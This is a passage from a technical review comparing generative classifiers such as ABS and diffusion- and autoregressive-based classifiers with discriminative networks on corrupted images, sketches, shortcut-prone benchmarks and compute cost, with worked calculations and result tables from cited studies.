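
The scoring rule suggests why the results vary so much. Let A and B be two fixed reconstructions, one for the right digit and one for a rival. A's lead is B's squared error minus A's. If the damage adds δᵢ to pixel i, the lead becomes

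new lead = old lead − 2 Σᵢ δᵢ (Bᵢ − Aᵢ)

The δᵢ² terms cancel because they add equally to the errors of both reconstructions. A damaged pixel affects the comparison only if the two reconstructions differ in brightness there.

Suppose A's reconstruction has a squared error of 10 and B's has 30. A zigzag then adds 20 white pixels to the background. Both reconstructions are blank at 18 of these pixels, and the other 2 fall on a stroke that only B has. A's error rises to 30 and B's to 46, so the gap between them shrinks only from 20 to 16. Scattered impulse noise should also raise the errors of all classes by similar amounts.

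An inverted stripe does something worse than add a shared cost. With pure black and white pixels, inversion turns every match inside the stripe into a mismatch and every mismatch into a match. Suppose the stripe covers 168 pixels, and the errors divide up like this:

| | Right digit (A) | Rival (B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error outside the stripe | 6 | 14 |
| Error inside, before inversion | 4 | 16 |
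| Error inside, after inversion | 164 | 152 |
| Total before | 10 | 30 |
| Total after | 170 | 166 |

The image is now classified as B, because the pixels inside the stripe that favoured A now favour B. The stripe runs down the middle of a centred digit, so it probably covers much of the evidence.

Fog reduces the penalty for misplaced ink. If it raises a black background pixel to grey level g, the error is (1 − g)² for a white reconstruction and g² for a black one. The extra error from ink is therefore 1 − 2g, which falls from 1 on a clean background to 0.4 at g = 0.3. Above mid-grey it becomes negative, so adding ink that the digit never had improves the score. Fog should therefore favour digits with a lot of ink, especially those with strokes where the fog is thickest.

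I inferred this explanation from the formula, and it fits the brightness result poorly. Brightening also changes most of the image, yet ABS labels 98.08% of those digits correctly, so the area of the damage can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps brightening raises the background evenly and mostly keeps it below mid-grey, so that misplaced ink still carries a large penalty everywhere, while fog varies from place to place. But brightening seems to push some backgrounds past mid-grey, judging by how badly it affects the adversarially trained CNN.

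The calculation also assumes that the reconstructions stay fixed, whereas ABS searches for new codes for the corrupted image. With only eight numbers to adjust, a generator probably can't copy a zigzag, but it might draw a bolder digit that covers part of a stripe. A direct test would record all ten scores before and after each corruption and check which digit scores highest. Mu and Gilmer publish only the accuracies, and no such test appears to exist.

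*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) provides indirect evidence. It uses flow models, reversible networks that allow exact calculation of an image's likelihood. With ten classes, the right class gets a probability of 99.999% if its log-likelihood exceeds each of the others by only about 20 bits. The model takes about 10,800 bits to describe a whole CIFAR-10 image. The evidence that decides the label is therefore a tiny part of the total, and a small error in modelling the rest can outweigh it if that error differs between classes.

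Their second experiment limits how far that argument applies. They replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey photographs from CIFAR-10 and trained a new model on these images. Its accuracy was 98%, even though nearly all the variation in the images had nothing to do with the digit. A generative classifier can evidently handle irrelevant pixels over a large area if its training images included them, whereas ABS's generators had no training images with stripes or fog. However, Fetaya and colleagues had also added a classification loss, so the generative part may not fully explain the accuracy.

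### Gaussian pixel error and bit flips

ABS assumes that each pixel differs from the reconstruction by Gaussian noise, while the HCN assumes that each pixel may flip. For pure black and white images, the squared error is the number of mismatched pixels, so the two assumptions can lead to the same comparison. Each mismatch lowers the log-likelihood by log((1 − p)/p) under symmetric flips with probability p, and by 1/(2σ²) under the Gaussian model. A flip probability of 0.1 corresponds to a σ of about 0.48.

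Both assumptions treat pixels as independent, but they differ in two ways that could matter for corrupted digits:

- Squared error charges the same for missing and extra ink, whereas the HCN's two flip probabilities can make missing ink cheaper, which helps with deletion.
- The Gaussian model accepts grey pixels and charges less for small differences. The HCN needs binary input, so someone has to choose a threshold first.

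Schott and colleagues' noise tests suggest that thresholding can make a classifier less robust to noise. The binarised version of ABS has the same network weights as the ordinary one, with small adjustments to the class scores, but about half as much Gaussian noise is enough to change its labels. Rounding treats a pixel at 0.51 like one at 1, which discards the difference between weak and strong evidence.

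The size of the assumed error may matter as much as its shape. Saremi (2020), *Learning and Inference in Imaginary Noise Models*, trained autoencoders on clean MNIST digits with an assumed error σ between 0.1 and 0.9. One completely wrong pixel adds 50 to the loss when σ is 0.1, and about 0.6 when σ is 0.9. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.9 is equivalent to multiplying the divergence term by 81, which pushes the codes towards typical values. The average squared reconstruction error rose from 1.97 to 20.7, so the reconstructions lost a lot of detail.

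With σ = 0.9, the model could still produce plausible digits from extremely noisy images, despite training only on clean ones. It also did so under heavy salt-and-pepper noise, which does not fit the Gaussian assumption. A standard autoencoder that assigns each pixel its own probability of being on failed under heavy Gaussian noise. One likely reason is that those probabilities can be extreme. If a pixel has a 0.1% chance of being on and it turns on, the penalty is 6.9, about eleven times the largest possible penalty for a pixel at σ = 0.9.

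Saremi's evidence is mostly pictures of reconstructions, and a reconstruction can look like a plausible digit but be the wrong one. In the paper's one numerical test of robust classification, a denoising model trained on noisy images performed best, by more than 35%. The obvious next step is to vary σ in ABS and measure accuracy on MNIST-C, but no published experiment appears to have done this. A larger σ might help with random noise, but it would not restore the evidence where a stripe reverses it.

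### Colour photographs and more classes

In a preliminary run on CIFAR-10, ABS reached only 54% accuracy. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that one autoencoder per class scales badly to more classes and more complex images. Before the gradient steps begin, ABS compares each test image with 8,000 random reconstructions per class, which is 80,000 for ten classes and would be 8 million for ImageNet's 1,000.

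*Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023) describes the same problem in models that recognise an object by rendering it in different poses. These models have to search for the best pose once per class, and because each class has its own feature extractor, the features aren't trained to distinguish classes. The paper's remedy, RCNet, combines classification and pose estimation in one architecture.

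Accuracy is also an obstacle. Fetaya and colleagues' flow model reached just 56.8% on CIFAR-10, close to ABS's result, when they trained it purely on likelihood. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most 3.3 of the thousands of bits needed to describe it, so learning to distinguish the classes barely improves the likelihood. Adding a classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihoods slightly worse.

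In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) largely removed this obstacle on CIFAR-10. They replaced the separate generators with a single network that receives the label as an extra input, because training one model per class was unstable and led to overfitting. Their generator, a type of diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images. Without an added classification loss, it reached 95.04% accuracy on clean images, almost matching a discriminative CNN's 95.42%.

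Its robustness did not improve as much. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's version of ImageNet-C. The generative model's scores come from a random tenth of the images because testing it was slow.

| Model | All corruptions (%) | Without noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score-based classifier | 76.24 | 75.71 |
| Discriminative CNN | 74.42 | 80.21 |

If the suite's 15 corruptions count equally, these averages imply about 78% accuracy on the three noise types for the generative model and 51% for the CNN. The generative model's whole advantage comes from noise, which it was trained to remove. On the other 12 corruptions, its average accuracy is 4.5 points lower than the CNN's.

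Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that squared pixel distance suits MNIST but not photographs, where it poorly matches what people see as similar. They also mention the hypothesis that a robust generative classifier needs a small code. ABS describes a digit with eight numbers, while the score-based model uses as many numbers as the image has pixel values and can represent far more of the damage. The two models differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

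## Diffusion and autoregressive image generators used as classifiers

Zimmermann and colleagues trained their generator on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Text-to-image programs such as Stable Diffusion can already draw thousands of kinds of object, and since 2023 researchers have used them as classifiers by measuring how well a photograph fits descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". Others have used generators trained on ImageNet's labels. Researchers can therefore compare generative and discriminative classifiers on ordinary photographs, though the generators need so much computation that many of the tests are small.

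### Classifying an image by removing noise

A diffusion model learns from pictures with random noise added. Its input is the noisy picture, the noise level and a label or caption, and it learns to predict the noise. A diffusion classifier uses such a network to label a new image x:

1. Choose a noise level t and draw noise ε, an independent Gaussian value for each pixel.
2. Mix the image with the noise: x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε. The number a depends on t and falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest.
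3. For each candidate label y, run the network on x_t and record the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, y, t)‖², where ε̂ is the predicted noise.
4. Repeat with other noise levels and draws, and average the errors for each label.
5. Choose the label with the smallest average.

The right label usually helps because it narrows down what is under the noise.

Some versions predict the clean image x̂ and compare it with x. At any given noise level, the two errors are proportional:

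‖x − x̂‖² = (1 − a)/a · ‖ε − ε̂‖²

The choice therefore affects only how much each noise level counts in the average.

As in ABS, the link to p(x|y) is a lower bound:

log p(x|y) ≥ A − E[ w_t · ‖ε − ε̂(x_t, y, t)‖² ]

E is the average over noise levels and draws, w_t is a weight for each level, and A is treated as the same for every label. If all labels are equally common, the label with the smallest weighted error has the highest bound. That label may not have the highest p(x|y), because the bound can be tighter for some labels than for others. Researchers tend to replace the theoretical weights with simpler ones, such as 1 at every level.

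In a simplified case, the ranking is exactly right. Suppose the images in each class vary around an average image μ_y, independently at each pixel and with the same variance s². The best possible noise predictor then has an expected error of

k · ‖x − μ_y‖² + a term that is the same for every label

where k = a(1 − a) / (a·s² + 1 − a)². The classifier picks the class whose average image is closest to x, which is also the class with the highest likelihood. The factor k approaches 0 at both ends of the noise scale. With very little noise, the picture is clear without the label. With very heavy noise, x_t is itself a good prediction of ε. The label makes the most difference in between.

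Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*. With standard diffusion training and a single noise level, accuracy on their main dataset peaked at 55.7%, around level 400 of 1,000. Averaging over 100 levels raised it to 83.7%.

### The cost of 1,000 classes

A CNN processes each image once. A diffusion classifier runs its network once for every label and every noise draw, so 1,000 classes and 250 draws would take 250,000 passes. The usual shortcut, as described by Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, is to use 25 draws for every label and then 250 for the five best. Their cost figures imply that the first 25 draws count towards the 250. For 1,000 classes, that makes

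25 × 1,000 + 225 × 5 = 26,125 passes

In their own test, with 100 classes, each image took about 415 trillion arithmetic operations. ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion, about 100,000 times fewer.

Computation time is more manageable with few classes. For seven facial expressions, Dong and colleagues' classifier takes 29.5 milliseconds per image with one noise level and 143 milliseconds with ten, compared with 5 to 15 milliseconds for three discriminative networks on the same hardware. Their corruption tests used 100 noise levels, which would take about 1.3 seconds per image if the time kept increasing at the same rate.

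### Predicting tokens instead of noise

An autoregressive generator first converts an image into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook of visual patterns. It then predicts each token from the label and the tokens before it:

log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁, y)

An autoregressive generator must produce tokens in order when it creates an image, but all the tokens are already available when it classifies one, so a single pass per class gives every term in the log-likelihood sum. Classifying an image among 1,000 classes therefore takes 1,000 passes, with no random draws to average. Each pass gives the exact likelihood of the token sequence under the model, though converting the image into tokens loses a little detail.

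Chen and colleagues used a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which predicts an image one grid of tokens at a time, from coarse to fine. The full sequence has 680 tokens, but the first five grids contain only 55. Coarse grids are often enough to rule out a hen when the picture shows a fish, so the method uses the first six grids to narrow the labels to ten, then uses the remaining computation to choose among them. It needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still about 1,100 times more than ResNet-50.

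Tokens may be a poor basis for classifying corrupted images. When Chen and colleagues slightly perturbed the encoder's output, the decoded picture barely changed, but 69% of the tokens did. Each changed token also alters the predictions for later grids. Combining the likelihoods of ten perturbed versions raised accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 88.3%, so this instability had been causing errors even there. Chen and colleagues did not test pixel noise, but it could plausibly change many tokens too.

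### Shape bias and distorted photographs

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion and the autoregressive model Parti. They scored each picture under the description "A bad photo of a" followed by the class name. The pictures came from 17 datasets with 16 broad categories. Twelve datasets contain pictures with a distortion such as blur, noise or rotation at increasing strengths, and the other five contain sketches, silhouettes and similar images. They compared the results with those of 52 standard discriminative models and 90 people.

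One dataset comes from the earlier test of whether CNNs rely on texture, and includes pictures such as a dog with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People have an average shape bias of 96%.

| Model | How it learned | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy over 17 datasets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
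| Imagen | diffusion, with captions | 99 | 71 |
| Stable Diffusion | diffusion, with captions | 93 | 69 |
| Parti | predicting tokens, with captions | 92 | 58 |
| ViT-22B | labels, 4 billion images | 87 | 80 |
| CLIP, one description per class | matching images with captions | 80 | 55 |
| CLIP, 80 descriptions per class | matching images with captions | 57 | 71 |
| ViT-L | labels, 14 million images | 42 | 73 |
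| ResNet-50 | labels, ImageNet | 21 | 56 |

All three generators have a shape bias within the human range of 92% to 99%. Imagen and Stable Diffusion also come close to people's overall accuracy, although nobody trained them to classify.

Shape bias does not predict accuracy well on these datasets. Parti has more than four times the shape bias of ResNet-50 but is only two points more accurate. Using more descriptions per class lowers CLIP's shape bias by 23 points and raises its accuracy by 16. The measure leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a model can have a high shape bias and still make many mistakes.

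The generators were about as accurate as people on most of the distortions, but considerably worse on rotated objects. They also struggled to draw a rotated dog, which suggests that they could not recognise what they could not generate. ABS may have had a similar problem with shifted digits. Imagen did much worse than people on images that kept only their high frequencies. Jaini and colleagues suspect that this was caused by their weighting of noise levels, which falls from 1 at the lowest level to 0.03 halfway up the scale.

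Differences in training data and input size complicate the comparison. Imagen was trained on about 860 million images and ResNet-50 on 1.28 million, so Imagen's 15-point lead is weak evidence about the effect of generative training. ViT-L is slightly more accurate than Imagen using about a sixtieth as many images, but it was trained with labels. Imagen also takes 64×64-pixel inputs. Shrinking a 224×224 photograph to that size averages about 12 pixels into one, which reduces independent pixel noise by a factor of 3.5 before classification. This shrinking cannot be the main reason for Stable Diffusion's accuracy, because that model takes 512×512 inputs.

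### Noise is already in the training data

Diffusion models train on noisy pictures, so a noisy photograph is less unfamiliar to them than to a CNN trained on clean ones. Suppose a test photograph has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of τ. After the classifier adds its own noise, the total noise has a standard deviation of

√(a·τ² + 1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, this is 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a clean photograph. The network's input is therefore very similar to a clean photograph at a slightly higher noise level, which it was trained to handle. It cannot predict the photograph's own noise, but that should raise the error by a similar amount for every label. The noising process does not produce anything like fog or rotation.

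This argument applies directly to models that work on pixels, such as Imagen. It applies less directly to Stable Diffusion, which adds noise to a compressed representation of the image, because pixel noise may look quite different after compression.

Jaini and colleagues tested part of this explanation by training a ResNet-50 with diffusion-style noise.

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy over 17 datasets (%) |
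| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training and testing | 21 | 56 |
| Noise added in training | 57 | 57 |
| Noise added in training and testing | 78 | 43 |

Noise training alone can therefore give a discriminative network most of the diffusion models' shape bias. It hardly improved the network's average accuracy, so this kind of training does not explain the accuracy of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

The control probably understates what noise training can do. Jaini and colleagues used very strong noise and did not tune it. According to their published code, the noise in half of the training images was at least as strong as the pixel scale, after allowing for the dimming of the picture. Rusak and colleagues got their best results on ImageNet-C with noise half that strong, and raised ResNet-50's accuracy by ten points. Only about a fifth of the images in the control had weaker noise than that.

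In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) put a simple classifier on top of a frozen diffusion model's internal features and found that it was less sensitive to high frequencies than an ordinary network. They think this is probably because the diffusion model was trained on noisy images. If so, diffusion models may share the weakness of Yin and colleagues' noise-trained CNNs, which coped better with noise but worse with fog and reduced contrast.

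### Noisy and blurred faces

Dong and colleagues followed the clean-training rule more closely in their facial-expression study. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on undamaged faces, then added Gaussian noise or blur to the test images. Their main dataset has 12,271 training images and 3,068 test images. They compared the model with three discriminative networks designed for facial expressions.

The standard version learns only to predict noise under the right label. Two other versions add a discriminative loss, which penalises the network unless its error under a wrong label exceeds its error under the right one by a margin. The margin depends on how hard the noise is to predict, which one version estimates with a neutral description ("A photo of a facial expression") and the other with the correct label. All figures are accuracy in per cent, and the numbers in the headings are standard deviations.

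| Model | Clean | Noise 20 | Noise 50 | Blur 2 | Blur 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APViT | 92.0 | 87.7 | 70.7 | 78.9 | 38.6 |
| POSTER | 92.1 | 87.2 | 46.2 | 90.7 | 78.1 |
| POSTER++ | 92.2 | 85.7 | 35.7 | 90.4 | 78.1 |
| Diffusion, standard training | 83.7 | 79.0 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| Diffusion, margin from neutral description | 89.1 | 87.9 | 80.4 | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| Diffusion, margin from correct label | 90.1 | 88.5 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 76.5 |

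Under heavy noise, the best diffusion classifier is 13.5 points more accurate than the best rival, but on clean faces it is two points less accurate. The two are about equally accurate at a noise level of 20.

The blur results are much less favourable. Standard diffusion training loses 22 points of accuracy even under mild blur, while POSTER loses about one. Dong and colleagues say their improved method is the most accurate under strong blur, but on this dataset that is true only of the version with the neutral description, which leads by 1.7 points.

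On a second dataset of film stills, blur barely reduces the standard version's accuracy, which is higher than that of all three other models at the highest blur level (47.7% against 44.7% for POSTER). That test has only 436 images, so a gap of three points could easily be chance. The original film stills may also contain some blur.

These results support combining generative and discriminative training, as the CompositionalNet experiments did for occlusion. They don't show that generating images caused the improvement under noise, because Dong and colleagues didn't include a discriminative network trained with noise. Stable Diffusion was also pretrained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, whereas some of the models it was compared with were pretrained on other face datasets.

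### Sketches and autoregressive models

Chen and colleagues reduced the problem of unequal training data by comparing models trained on ImageNet. They tested the models on clean photographs from 100 classes and on several collections of unusual images, with ten images per class. "Renditions" are images such as paintings, toys and cartoons. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

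| Model | Clean | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 45.5 | 44.0 | 2.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 50.3 | 44.6 | 6.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 55.2 | 51.3 | 14.4 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3 | 53.7 | 38.3 | 16.2 |
| VAR, basic | 83.3 | 36.0 | 30.6 | 10.3 |
| VAR, improved | 89.3 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 10.0 |
| MeanFlow | 50.3 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

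The improved VAR classifier nearly matches the diffusion classifier on clean photographs but is about 20 points less accurate on sketches. Both are generative, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier's robustness to sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective.

MeanFlow does not fit that conclusion well. It also learns from mixtures of images and noise, yet it labels only 3.9% of the sketches correctly. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results to larger prediction errors, which is plausible given its low accuracy on clean photographs. Still, training on noisy images is evidently not enough to make a classifier robust. VAR's fragile tokens could also explain part of its disadvantage against the diffusion model, which has no codebook.

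On sketches, the diffusion classifier has only a small lead over discriminative models. It is 3.4 points more accurate than ResNet-101, but with about 1,000 sketches, a gap of less than four points may be due to chance. On renditions, it is less accurate than even ResNet-50.

VAR's improvement on clean photographs came partly from a fine-tuning loss that penalises a good fit under the wrong label, as Dong and colleagues' margin does. By itself, this loss raised clean accuracy from 83.3% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 36.0% to 34.8%. Adding a discriminative loss therefore does not reliably improve robustness, even if it helps with noisy faces.

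### Avoiding shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, point out that earlier results on synthetic corruptions may reflect extra pretraining data or a robustness specific to diffusion models. They trained all their models from scratch and tested them on distribution shifts that do not involve corrupted images.

In CelebA, for example, the task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. A discriminative network can label most training photographs correctly by using gender. Its loss on those photographs is close to zero, so further training on them teaches it little about hair. A generative model has to predict the whole photograph, including the hair, however well gender predicts the label.

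The table gives accuracy in per cent on the group with the lowest accuracy or, for Camelyon17, on images from a new hospital. The best discriminative score comes from ordinary training or one of three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Benchmark | Task | Best discriminative | Generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | kind of bird, against misleading backgrounds | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | blond hair | 68.9 | 69.4 |
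| Camelyon17 | tumours in tissue slides | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments (text) | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier does best on all five, but its margin varies widely. The Waterbirds result is the strongest evidence that modelling the whole image can help when a convenient cue becomes unreliable.

On CivilComments, Li and colleagues' generative text classifier leads by 3.3 points on the worst group. This lead can't come from denoising, because the classifier is autoregressive and trains without added noise. But it is almost 11 points less accurate than the best competing classifier on ordinary comments (79.8% against 90.6%), so the text result is at best a trade-off.

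Avoiding shortcuts could also help a model when noise destroys an easy cue, but it would not give the model a way to handle a zigzag drawn across a digit.

### Snow and cartoon styles

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) report the clearest recent result against diffusion classifiers. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of ImageNet objects and then gradually add weather or change the style, producing series of similar pictures such as a dog in a garden with more and more snow. An automatic filter removed most pictures that no longer showed the right object.

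The full study covers 14 image changes and more than 40 classifiers. Because of the compute required, it tests an ImageNet-trained diffusion classifier on only two changes, snow and cartoon style, with about 12,000 images. It compares this classifier with a vision transformer trained on labels and a masked autoencoder, a transformer that first learns to fill in hidden patches of images and then trains on labels.

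| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Diffusion classifier | 0.106 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.07 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.05 |

The diffusion classifier loses about twice as much accuracy as the masked autoencoder, and the gap widens as the changes get stronger. The supervised transformer is not a very strong baseline, since a standard one trained on ImageNet was the least robust of five architectures of similar size over all 14 changes.

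The masked autoencoder's result suggests that learning to reconstruct images can help even when the final classifier is discriminative. The comparison does not isolate that benefit, because the models differ in other ways.

One possible reason for the diffusion classifier's larger losses is that some labels describe the change itself. ImageNet has classes such as snowplough and ski, and snow fits those labels better than it fits "dog". Heavy snow could therefore lower the error for the wrong labels over a large part of the picture. A cartoon dog may also fit "comic book" well, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that discriminative models make this mistake too. They did not publish the diffusion classifier's wrong answers, which would help test this explanation.

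The result is limited because it combines two changes into one average, and a cartoon style is not a corruption in the usual sense. The test pictures also come from a diffusion model, and it is unclear whether that helps or harms a diffusion classifier.

### Tests on the standard corruption suites

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a diffusion or autoregressive classifier on ImageNet-C or CIFAR-10-C. The most direct evidence is still Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 test on CIFAR-10-C, where the generative model's advantage came entirely from the noise corruptions.

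Later tests give similar results. Diffusion classifiers do better under strong random noise, including on faces. Generators do worse than people on rotated images, and discriminative models do better when results for snow and cartoon images are averaged. Results for blur vary with the dataset and the training loss. In Jaini and colleagues' tests, the generators roughly matched people on images with reduced contrast. None of these studies separately compares a diffusion classifier with a discriminative network on fog or compression.

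Results with data augmentation further weaken the case for diffusion classifiers. In a preliminary experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues trained their generator with more varied image alterations, which raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76% to about 83%. A discriminative network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, reached 89%. For both models, some of the training alterations may resemble the test corruptions.

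The amount of computation required is one likely reason for the lack of tests on ImageNet-C. The full suite has 3.75 million images. At 26,125 passes per image through a network the size of the one Chen and colleagues used, it would take about three and a half years on a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

LAION-C would take much less compute, because it has far fewer images and only 16 classes. Scoring one description per class with the same two-stage method would take 1,525 passes per image and under three days for the whole dataset on that processor. None of its six distortions is random pixel noise, so a diffusion classifier would not have the advantage of training on the test corruption.
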